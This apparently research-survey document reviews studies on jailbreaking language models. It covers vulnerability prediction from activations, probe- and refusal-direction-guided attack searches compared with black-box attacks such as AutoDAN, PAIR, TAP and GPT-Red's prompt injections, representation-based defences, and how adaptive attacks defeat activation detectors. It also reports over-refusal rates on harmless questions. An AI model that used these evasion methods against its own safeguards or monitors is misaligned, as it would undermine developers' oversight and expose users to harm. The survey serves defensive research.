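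Harmless prompts produced maps about as useful as those from a typical category of harmful prompts. Angell and colleagues had also found that harmless prompts carry information about jailbreaks, but Helm and colleagues needed only the models' answers. Some of what activations show about a model's vulnerability can therefore be learned without access to them.

The map can also capture changes that don't alter the weights, such as a different system prompt. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, and attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%. With 50 prompts, the combined method scored 0.86 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of these setups. Park and colleagues had found that system prompts had similarly large effects, so comparing two models under default settings may not show how they behave when deployed.

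Helm and colleagues predict how vulnerable a model is overall, whereas Angell and colleagues studied whether the same jailbreaks work on two models. A model's overall vulnerability and the specific jailbreaks that work on it can have different causes. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks succeeded, but it had little influence on which prompts worked.

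### Scoring a model without generating text

In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) also predict overall vulnerability, but from activations alone. They run recorded conversations through a model and take the activation just before each reply would begin. The conversations are of four kinds: ordinary ones, jailbreaks, the same jailbreaks with the assistant's replies replaced by refusals, and plain harmful requests.

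They first find the few directions along which activations vary most in ordinary conversations. For every conversation, including the ordinary ones, they then measure the angle at which its activations move away from that region from one turn to the next. The separation between two kinds of conversation is the difference between their distributions of angles. The safety score averages two ratios:

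score = ½ × (separation of jailbreaks from ordinary conversations / separation of plain harmful requests from ordinary conversations) + ½ × (smallest / largest separation of jailbreaks from refused jailbreaks during the conversation)

The first ratio is high if the model's activations respond to a disguised request almost as strongly as to an open one. The second is high if the difference between complying with the jailbreak and refusing it does not shrink as the conversation continues.

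Lin and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of more than 40 models with rankings from 21 red-teaming tests, in which the models answered attacks. The rankings agreed closely within model families but less well across the whole set. The ratios can be misleading across families. For example, Llama 3 8B did far better than Mistral 7B in the red-teaming tests, but its two ratios were lower, at 0.24 and 0.08 compared with 0.35 and 0.34.

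The choice of jailbreaks also affects the score. When Lin and colleagues compared model rankings across four jailbreak datasets, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.54, which means that any two datasets put a given pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time on average.

The method reportedly needs less than 1% of the tokens and running time of red-teaming. The token figure understates the computation, because each pass through the model is counted as one token even though the model has to read the whole conversation. The method still saves a lot of work by avoiding generation and judging. But it needs a supply of jailbreaks, so it does not predict a model's weaknesses before anyone has an attack.

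Internal scores may be more useful for monitoring a model during training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be safer, the separation between successful and refused jailbreaks changed before the refusal rate in 74% of training runs. It changed before the rate of unsafe replies in 45% of runs and after it in 48%, so it was not an early signal of changes in that rate.

### What internal access adds

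None of these studies compares activations with recorded answers on the same models and jailbreaks. Internal access seems hard to justify for estimating a model's overall vulnerability, since 50 prompts and a judge already give a good estimate. Activations would have to give a good estimate with less effort, or at a stage when the model cannot yet give meaningful answers.

Recorded behaviour can also help predict which particular jailbreaks will work on a model. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from by comparing its refusals with those of one known model from each run. With 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts, they were right 98% of the time. Two copies of the same run are vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks, so someone could predict most of one copy's weaknesses without seeing any activations, but only if another copy had already been fully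 tested.

Internal access is more useful when there is no such copy, or when a jailbreak is new and has no results on any model yet. But it is mostly developers who could use it. An attacker cannot compute the neighbour measure for a closed model and would have to guess from its answers how similar it is to public models. The developer could run the same harmless prompts through its own model and the public ones, find out which public models are most similar, and start by testing the jailbreaks that work on those.

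Chang and colleagues have released their models' weights and the results for each prompt. Researchers could measure how similarly models from two pretraining runs arrange harmless prompts in their internal representations and how similarly they answer them, then test directly which similarity better predicts shared vulnerabilities. Because the models have the same architecture and safety training, differences between model families could not explain the result.

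## Whether search guided by internal signals finds attacks that black-box search misses

Someone who can read a model's activations could use them to search for new jailbreaks as well as to sort known ones. Geometry-guided search scores each candidate prompt by its effect on the activations, for example how far the prompt lowers their projection onto the refusal direction. Most automated searches instead use the model's output, either the probability of an affirmative opening or only the text of the replies.

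An internal score might help a search when the model is almost certain to refuse every candidate prompt. The replies all look alike, but some prompts may weaken the internal refusal signal more than others, and the search can build on those. But it may also find prompts that lower the signal without getting the model to comply.

### Cost, success rate and new finds

Guided search could need less compute per attack than black-box search, succeed on more requests, or succeed on requests that black-box search fails to break. Only the last would mean that it finds attacks black-box search misses.

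Guided search can find attacks that black-box search misses even if its overall success rate is lower. Suppose researchers try both on the same 100 harmful requests, and black-box search finds a working attack for 60 of them and guided search for 58. If both succeed on 50 of the same requests, guided search adds 8 that black-box search missed, and together they succeed on 68.

Success rates alone only set limits on this number. If black-box search breaks B of N requests and guided search breaks G, the number that only guided search breaks is

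at least G − B (or 0, if G is smaller than B)

at most G or N − B, whichever is smaller

In the example, it could be anything from 0 to 40. Finding the exact number requires comparing the two lists of broken requests.

The exact number also needs a control, because these searches depend partly on chance. A second run of the black-box search would break some requests that the first run missed. If it broke 7 more, the 8 from guided search would be little evidence that internal signals helped.

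### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison tests guided search against a strong black-box search, with the same target model, requests, judge and amount of computation for both. Results from different papers rarely meet these conditions. *Activation Surgery* (2026), which describes a jailbreak that edits activations directly, leaves out comparisons with other attacks because those attacks assume different access to the model and many papers count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success.

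The reported success rate of a competing attack can vary widely between papers, as it does for AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak template, makes many small changes to its wording, and keeps the versions that make the model most likely to begin its answer affirmatively. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoDAN succeeded on none of 159 requests on Llama 3.2 3B. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own version of AutoDAN succeeded on all 100 requests on the same model. The two papers used different requests and judges. Whether a guided search that succeeded on half its requests seemed better than AutoDAN would depend on which of these results it was compared with.

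### Replacing the output score with a probe

Collu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with a version that differed only in how it scored candidates. They trained probes to distinguish prompts a model should refuse from harmless ones, and the modified version favoured the candidates that a probe rated least likely to be refused. The probe reads an intermediate layer, so scoring a candidate doesn't require running the later layers. In both versions, the model then answers the top-scoring candidates in full, and a judge checks whether any reply is harmful.

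| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template without search | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Guided version, depending on the probe | 92–100% | 82–96% | 28–82% |

On the 27-billion-parameter model, the most successful probe cut the time for generating and scoring candidates by 72%, from 17.4 to 4.8 seconds per step. But the whole attack still took 754 seconds on average, compared with 868 without the probe, and the difference was not statistically significant. The guided search needed more steps, and most of its time seems to have gone into producing and judging full replies, which the probe does not speed up.

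Collu and colleagues also reversed the score on the two smaller models, so that the search favoured candidates the probe considered most likely to be refused. If the search had depended on the probe, it should then have failed, but it still succeeded on 90% to 99% of requests on Llama and 89% to 92% on Qwen. Trying many rewordings was apparently enough to jailbreak these models.

They did not report a reversed search on the largest model, but the choice of probe clearly mattered there. Probes on the first layer led to attack success rates of 28% and 32%, compared with 79% and 82% for probes somewhat deeper in the network. The most accurate probe, which classified 99.5% of test prompts correctly, led to a success rate of 73%, while one that classified 96.7% correctly led to 82%, although this gap could be due to chance with only 100 requests.

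AutoDAN broke every request on Llama and all but 11 on the largest model, which left guided search few or no new requests to break. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best guided run broke 96 requests and AutoDAN broke 87, so the guided run must have broken at least nine that AutoDAN missed. But one of the reversed runs broke 92, including at least five that AutoDAN missed, even though its score steered the search the wrong way. Another round of search can evidently find new attacks without help from the internal signal.

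The guided search sometimes found prompts that transferred better than AutoDAN's. Prompts made on the largest model with the deeper probes worked on the 4-billion-parameter model about 50% of the time, compared with 27% for AutoDAN's. In the other direction, prompts made with seven of the eight probes beat AutoDAN's 15%. Prompts made on Llama mostly transferred less well than AutoDAN's. The two searches thus seem to find different prompts, though these could still break the same requests.

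### Adding an internal signal to suffix search

In their study of suffix transfer, Ball and colleagues kept the usual goal of getting the model to open with an affirmative reply, and added a reward for push, which is how far a suffix moves the activation away from the refusal direction. They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with 20 requests. For each reward weight, they made 2,000 suffixes and tried each on all 20 requests, giving 40,000 pairs.

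The number of successful pairs rose from 552 without the reward to 855 with the best of six weights, raising the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. At the two highest weights, only 373 and 406 pairs succeeded, fewer than without the reward. Rewarding the orthogonal shift gave a similar pattern in a smaller test of 2,000 pairs, where successes rose from 29 to 53 at the best weight and fell to 2 at the highest. Too high a weight may steer the search toward moving the activations rather than getting the model to comply.

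These gains might not include any newly broken requests. A suffix that works on all 20 requests counts as 20 successes, so 16 such suffixes could account for the 303 extra pairs.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, report a much larger gain. Their objective penalises the refusal direction throughout the model. It also replaces the usual affirmative opening with the reply the model gives when researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 58% of 50 requests, compared with 2% for the ordinary suffix search. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which raised the success rate to 50% even with the usual opening.

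Guided search must therefore have broken at least 28 requests that the ordinary search missed. But the 2% understates what ordinary suffixes can do, because it counts each suffix only on the request it was made for. When Huang and colleagues tried the best of the 50 ordinary suffixes on every request, it broke 18% of them.

They also found that ordinary suffixes worked better, on average, on other requests than on the ones they were optimized for. This suggests that the output score is a poor guide even when searching for a suffix for a single request, which would explain why an internal signal helps.

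Adding the same objective to AutoDAN produced prompts that transferred well from Llama 3 to closed models. The best prompt succeeded on 76% of held-out requests to GPT-4o and 52% to GPT-4, compared with 56% and 14% for ordinary AutoDAN. An attacker can therefore benefit from internal signals without access to the target's activations. The comparison prompts were also made on Llama 3, so the test does not show how well a search that queried the GPT models directly would have done.

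Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, compared a probe-guided suffix search with an output-based one on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The probe-guided search succeeded 80% to 91% of the time, and the output-based search 0% to 85%. On Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 80% and 0%. A different output-based search may easily find attacks that this one missed, since Collu and colleagues' version of AutoDAN broke every request on the same model, though they used a different selection of requests.

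Winninger and colleagues also tried targeting a single middle layer. The search made the activations there look harmless, but later layers reversed the change and the model refused every time. Targeting several layers spread through the network worked. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, likewise had more success suppressing the refusal direction at all layers and positions than at a single one. The larger models they tested resisted both the guided and the ordinary suffix search, but their computing power was limited, and a longer search might have shown a difference between the two methods.

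### Guided search against black-box search

The ordinary suffix searches in these comparisons use the model's gradients, so they need white-box access too. The comparisons test whether internal signals guide a search better than outputs do, but not whether internal signals find attacks that a black-box search would miss. AutoDAN is closer to a black-box search because it needs only output probabilities, but many commercial chatbots do not reveal those either.

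Mura and colleagues tested a guided search that replaces words in a request to bring its activation closer to those of harmless prompts. They compared it with PAIR and TAP, two attacks that need only the text of the model's replies. PAIR rewrites the request, and TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting and dropping the weak ones. The guided search had the highest success rate on three of four models, but fell far behind on R2D2, a model trained to resist optimised attacks.

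None of these studies counts the requests on which only guided search succeeded, but their success rates set limits on that number. The table gives these limits per 100 requests, comparing the best guided version with the strongest rival listed for each model.

| Study and target | Rival | Rival's success | Guided success | Broken only by guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | AutoDAN | 100% | 100% | 0 |
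| Collu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 4B | AutoDAN | 87% | 96% | 9 to 13 |
| Collu and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 27B | AutoDAN | 89% | 82% | 0 to 11 |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 | Suffix search | 2% | 58% | 56 to 58 |
| Winninger and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Suffix search | 0% | 80% | 80 |
| Mura and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | PAIR | 7% | 11% | 4 to 11 |
| Mura and colleagues, Vicuna 13B | TAP | 70% | 75% | 5 to 30 |
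| Mura and colleagues, Qwen 7B | TAP | 70% | 87% | 18 to 30 |
| Mura and colleagues, R2D2 | TAP | 79% | 22% | 0 to 21 |

The largest numbers of attacks found only by guided search come from comparisons with a method that almost never succeeded. The best evidence that guided search finds attacks a capable black-box method misses comes from Qwen 7B, where it succeeded on at least 28 of 159 requests that TAP failed on. On R2D2, however, TAP succeeded on at least 90 that guided search failed on.

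Even the Qwen result does not show that the internal signal led to the new attacks. Mura and colleagues' search changes a few words, while PAIR and TAP rewrite the request at length, so this difference in editing could explain why the search found attacks they missed. PAIR or TAP might also succeed on some of the requests where they failed if they were run again.

### What an attacker can find without activations

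The strongest black-box attackers are now much more capable than PAIR or TAP. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Its main task is prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

GPT-Red does not have access to the target's activations. It can query the target a limited number of times, and it sometimes has access to everything the target did in response, often including token probabilities. This is more than an ordinary chatbot user would see, but all of it comes from the target's output.

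OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent models, whereas Collu and colleagues ran their guided searches on at most four GPUs.

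OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), gives results from a copy of a public prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Much of this advantage may come from being able to test attacks before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could query the target.

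These rates also do not show how much the human successes overlap with GPT-Red's. The human successes could all fall within the 84% where GPT-Red succeeded, or all within the 16% where it failed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

GPT-Red found a kind of attack that was new to its developers. The attack plants text that imitates the target model's reasoning, and the target acts on the text as if it were its own. According to OpenAI, such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Another research group independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time.

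Black-box search can also find weaknesses specific to one model. When trained against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow style of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine models. The attacks it found for one model often failed on the others. Chang and colleagues had found that models differ in which jailbreaks work on them, and an attacker can evidently discover some of these differences by querying models and reading their answers.

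GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so its results are weaker evidence about the attacks the guided searches were built to find.

### The missing comparison

The direct evidence on guided search comes mostly from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, though Mura and colleagues also tested one with 20 billion and Collu and colleagues one with 27 billion. Collu and colleagues conclude that probes become more useful as models grow, but they base this on one large model, where their guided search succeeded on fewer requests than AutoDAN. The only evidence for the most capable models comes from attacks that transferred from smaller ones. None of these studies compares guided search with an attacker as strong as GPT-Red.

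Some researchers use internal signals to make tests more varied. This comes closer to looking for missed attacks than trying to raise the success rate does. They borrow the idea of coverage from software testing, where it means the share of a program that the tests have run. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2024) uses the neurons that prompts activate to choose tests and guide the creation of new jailbreaks. *RACC* (2026) instead measures coverage of safety-related directions, and finds that this identifies good jailbreak prompts better than counting neurons does. But a prompt that produces an unusual internal state won't necessarily get the model to comply with a request it refuses under other prompts, and RACC's advantage over neuron counting doesn't show that it would beat black-box search.

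*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) shows how to measure what one source of attacks adds, although it doesn't use internal signals. It describes an automated attacker with a library of methods, some designed by people and some proposed by the system itself. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker's success rate was 82% with the whole library and 75% with only the human methods, so the system's own proposals added seven percentage points. (The paper's text gives 86% for the whole library, which would make the gain larger.)

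A developer could measure the contribution of internal signals in the same way. It could run two copies of an attacker like GPT-Red on the same requests with the same amount of computation, giving one copy only the target model's output and the other both the output and the reading of a refusal probe. It would also need to rerun the output-only copy, to see how many requests a second attempt breaks by chance that the first did not. If the copy with the probe broke clearly more of these new requests than the rerun did, the internal signal would have helped the attacker find attacks that black-box search missed.

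## What defences built on representations show

If attacks work by changing particular directions or features inside a model, protecting them should also stop attacks that the defenders never trained on. Defences therefore test this account, although a lower attack success rate alone does not confirm it. A defence might work because it trained the model on more refusals, made it refuse almost everything, or damaged it so badly that its answers are useless. To rule these out, researchers need to compare the defence with one that does not target those directions or features, and check how the model handles ordinary requests.

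### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. Their method does not teach the model to refuse. It retrains the model so that harmful content no longer produces the activations it produced before, which derails the answer. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give the training loss as

loss = c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ × ‖g − g′‖

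Here h and h′ are the activations of the original and the retrained model on harmful text, and g and g′ are their activations on harmless text. The first term reaches zero when h′ is at right angles to h. The second term penalises any change in the activations on harmless text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

Later tests have given mixed results on how well this works. *HARC* reports that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, with almost no loss of general ability, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

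Assogba and colleagues found that circuit breakers made replies to harmful requests nearly unreadable on three of four models. Circuit breakers are supposed to derail these replies, so the low readability scores partly reflect the defence working as intended. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Better evidence of damage comes from instruction following, where the two Gemma models' scores fell from 65.7% to 46.3% and from 81.1% to 35.0%.

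In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) report that in 2024 Schwinn and Geisler broke both released circuit-breaker models on every request. The attack altered the numbers that represent the input tokens, which nobody can do by typing a prompt. The models could evidently still produce harmful answers, but the result does not show that a text prompt could elicit them.

### Refusal that survives the loss of a direction

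Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that removing one direction can disable refusal. They add that six different jailbreaks all weaken this direction, by up to 83%. They call such refusal "fail-open", because the model complies when part of its safety mechanism fails. To make it fail closed, they train the model in rounds:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
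2. Remove this direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from the activations at all layers and tokens on harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, and to answer harmless prompts as the original model did.
4. Repeat, for up to ten rounds.

The removal step is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything found so far. If the first two rounds found (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (4, 3, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), and the model has to learn to refuse using the third number.

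Coalson and Hong's defence cut the average success rate of six attacks from 28.4% to 1.6% across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They trained on plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. They also ran three of the attacks, including PAIR, afresh against each defended model. But the attacks were not completely new, because they had used five of them to decide which round's model to keep.

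The best evidence that the extra directions matter comes from a variant of the method that removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still rely on older ones. When Coalson and Hong later removed all ten directions from Llama 3 8B, harmful requests succeeded 97% of the time on the model trained with the variant and 1% of the time on the model with the full training. On Gemma 2 2B, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often against the model trained with the variant as against the fully trained one.

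FlipAttack, which disguises the wording of a request, succeeded 82% of the time against a Gemma 2 9B model that had received only extra refusal training. The attack lowered the activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activation while the model replied cut the success rate to 0%, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

Defences that don't single out a refusal direction can do nearly as well as those that do. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, then trains the model to resist. Jailbreaks succeeded against it 2.1% of the time on average, and the difference from the refusal-direction defence's 1.6% was not statistically significant. Even when models were trained only on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, jailbreaks succeeded just 2.2% to 2.6%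 of the time on three of the five models.

The new method's advantage is clearer on harmless questions that sound risky. The original models answered 92.4% of these on average, the fail-closed models 79.6% and the models with latent adversarial training 61.2%. The fail-closed models' score may be higher partly because their training included 200 other questions from the same collection. Their accuracy on general tests barely changed.

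Redundant refusal directions did not protect every model when the attacker could write the start of the reply. Llama 3 8B, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best, gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests under this attack. The rate was at most 5.5% on three other models.

### Training harmfulness and refusal together

*HARC* found that some jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal direction and others its harmfulness direction, so its training method strengthens both. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

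L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the activations' cosine similarities with the two directions, and m is a target. With a target of 0.5, a prompt that reads 0.6 on harmfulness and 0.1 on refusal has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up the refusal reading. For harmless prompts the loss penalises any positive reading. The same rules apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of a reply, in case the model recognises harm only once it has begun to answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to stay close to the original model on harmless ones.

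This loss raises the two readings separately on the training prompts and does not make one depend on the other. *HARC* acknowledges that the link between them is indirect.

The table compares the method with a model trained on the same data only to write the replies, without any term for the directions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Replies only | With directions | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | Replies only | With directions |
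|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Harmless questions refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the protection came from ordinary training. On Llama, training without the directions cut the average attack success rate from 43.0% to 15.7%, and training with them cut it to 9.2%. The larger benefit was that the model trained with the directions refused far fewer harmless questions. But the comparison model also lacked the term that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original, so that term may account for much of the improvement.

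CodeAttack still worked in most of the cases where it had worked before. This was predictable from the earlier measurements, since its prompts look nearly harmless on both directions. *HARC* attributes the failure to the loss having almost nothing to amplify when an activation is at right angles to a direction. That explanation is doubtful, because the gradient of cosine similarity has size sin θ / ‖h‖, where θ is the angle between the activation h and the direction, so the similarity changes fastest at right angles. A simpler possibility is that training on openly harmful requests taught the model little about requests disguised as code.

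The model can learn to resist CodeAttack. Combining the direction-based method with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, reduced CodeAttack's success rate on Llama to 6.0%, compared with 15.7% for preference training alone. On Qwen, however, PAIR, persuasive rewriting and DeepInception succeeded more often against the combination than against the direction-based method alone.

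### Changing activations while the model runs

Some defences leave the model's weights alone and edit its activations as it runs. CC-Delta, the method of Assogba and colleagues, looks for sparse-autoencoder features that a jailbreak changes and pushes them back:

1. Run the same harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak template.
2. Record the features on the words of the request itself, ignoring the template.
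3. Subtract each feature's average strength in the jailbreak from its average strength in the plain request.
4. Keep features that shift consistently across many such pairs, and rank them by the size of their median shift divided by its standard deviation.
5. While the model runs, add the average shift, times a chosen strength, to the top-ranked features.

In CC-Delta, the autoencoder matters only for choosing the features. Its decoder is linear apart from a constant, so the edit amounts to adding the same fixed vector to every activation. The edit therefore does not depend on whether a prompt has suppressed a feature, and it shifts the activations of harmless prompts as much as those of harmful ones.

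Assogba and colleagues learned the edits from five template attacks and tested them on those five and eight others. The table covers all the attacks except PAIR. A safety score of 100 means no reply was harmful. The CC-Delta results use the safest settings that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than about ten points. The reminder is a line of text asking the model to behave responsibly, and the filter is OpenAI's moderation service, which checks only the prompt.

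| | No defence | Reminder | Filter | CC-Delta | Instruction following, before and after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 82.2 | 63.3 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 84.3 | 70.5 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

With the ten-point limit, the text filter did better than CC-Delta on every model, and the reminder also did better on Llama. The comparison favours the filter, because Assogba and colleagues assumed that it did not reduce the model's usefulness and so did not count any harmless prompts it would block. CC-Delta can reach higher safety scores than the filter if it is allowed to reduce usefulness further. Against PAIR on Llama, CC-Delta scored 32.0 with the ten-point limit and 66.7 with a 25-point limit, while the filter scored 36.0. Settings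 that brought safety close to 100 on the other attacks made the models' replies to harmful requests largely unreadable.

The choice of features still mattered. A standard steering vector, built from the average difference between the same pairs of prompts, scored only 18.3 against PAIR on Llama with the ten-point limit. CC-Delta's features, though learned from templates, thus also worked against an attack that rewrites the whole request.

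Those features are harder to interpret. On Llama, the top 25 were all less active in jailbreaks, and 19 did not activate at all, which supports the idea that jailbreaks suppress features. But their automatic labels mention things like musicians, health drinks and Java classes, and only a few are obviously related to harm. CC-Delta may be restoring something that the labels describe badly.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replace the activation at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so later layers receive only what a limited set of dictionary entries can express. Across six models, the median success rate of suffixes optimised against the model under test fell from 55.0% to 19.1%.

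This could mean that the reconstruction removes what the suffixes exploit, or that it makes the model worse at answering. Using fewer dictionary entries protected the models more, which fits both explanations. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made for the undefended model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active entries and 21.2% with about 310. Saiyed and colleagues did not measure the models' general abilities.

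Results on ready-made jailbreak prompts favour the second explanation. The average attack success rate, as scored by one judge, fell from 23.2% to 16.0% after the reconstruction. But when any reply without a refusal was counted as a success, the rate was 96.0% before and 96.9% after. That rate should also have fallen if the reconstruction had restored refusal.

Saiyed and colleagues also argue that suffixes share a small set of features. They compared the most active features in pairs of texts, dividing the number of features that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The result averaged 0.36 for two suffixes, 0.33 for two random texts, and 0.09 for a suffix and a random text. So suffixes differ from random texts, but they are not much more similar to one another than random texts are.

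### Detecting attacks from activations

A detector flags suspicious prompts and leaves the model unchanged. Derya and Sunar built one, Representation Trajectory Verification, to replace JBShield, which compares a prompt's activations with one direction for toxic content and another for a particular family of jailbreaks. JBShield needs examples from each family, whereas the new detector needs only plain harmful and harmless prompts. It measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, and flags the prompt if the resulting 15 numbers fit neither the harmful nor the harmless group.

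To measure the fit, it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of 15 readings, μ is the average of these lists for a group, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix. The prompt's score is its distance to the nearer group. With a single reading, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose harmless prompts average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and harmful ones average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A prompt with a reading of 0.15 is then 7.5 standard deviations from the harmless average and 5 from the harmful one, so its score is 5, which is high enough to look suspicious.

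The detector's threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. At that setting, it caught every prompt from five of nine standard attacks on Llama 3 8B. It caught 88% of optimised suffixes (JBShield caught 98%), 72% of AutoDAN's prompts (JBShield 97%) and 58% of PAIR's (JBShield 77%). Two of the five attacks it caught completely used requests written in Zulu and requests encoded in Base64. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the detector may have reacted to the unusual format more than to the attack.

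*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built for commercial traffic to detect dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the activations of the model writing the reply screens every exchange. Exchanges it flags go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only decides which exchanges the second stage checks.

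The probe gives each token a score from its activation, and training averages the scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

average score at token t = (1/M) Σ (w · hₛ + b), summed over the last M tokens s

The averaging stops one odd token from marking a whole exchange as harmful. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations. The complete system uses about a fortieth as much compute as running a single large classifier on every exchange, and about an eighth as much as an earlier two-stage version without probes.

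In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, a low rate that matters when attacks are rare. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. On recorded jailbreaks, combining probes with the separate classifier worked better than either alone, so activations seem to contain information that the classifier misses in the text.

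These probes are weak evidence for the geometric account of jailbreaks, though. Cunningham and colleagues trained them to recognise harmful exchanges, and a probe can do this without measuring the refusal direction or anything else that makes an attack succeed.

### When attackers adapt

A detector's accuracy on past attacks depends on which attacks people happened to try. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 working jailbreaks. Once it is in use, attackers will drop those 95 and share the other five. The detector will then catch none of the jailbreaks in circulation, even though neither it nor the model has changed. The same applies to a probe that predicts which jailbreaks will succeed, if defenders use its predictions to block them.

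Attackers have defeated several activation-based detectors by adapting their attacks to them. The attack success rate against JBShield, for example, rose from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4%.

Attacks adapted to the defence also weakened Saiyed and colleagues' sparse autoencoder defence on some models. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made for the undefended model succeeded 9.2% of the time once the autoencoder was in place, but suffixes made for the defended model succeeded 38.1% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapted suffixes succeeded less often than the original ones (14.2% compared with 22.5%), so the search for suffixes does not always find a way around the defence.

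Rerunning an existing attack on the defended model is only a partly adaptive test. PAIR, for example, can adapt to the defended model's replies, but it does not target the defence's internal directions. Coalson and Hong ran tests of this kind, and Assogba and colleagues did so with PAIR. *HARC* did not test against attackers who know which directions its training protects.

### What defenders can do in response

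Defenders can adapt too, most simply by retraining on the attacks that got through. *HARC* suggests adding attacks like CodeAttack to the data used to calculate its directions, and OpenAI made a recent model much more resistant by training it on GPT-Red's attacks. But retraining helps only after someone has found a new attack.

Defenders can also check several signals, so that an attack must get past all of them. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Adding more readings of the same kind may therefore do little. Derya and Sunar argue that their detector resists attacks because the changes an attack needs to prevent refusal conflict with the changes it needs to look harmless. They do not attribute this resistance to the number of readings the detector uses.

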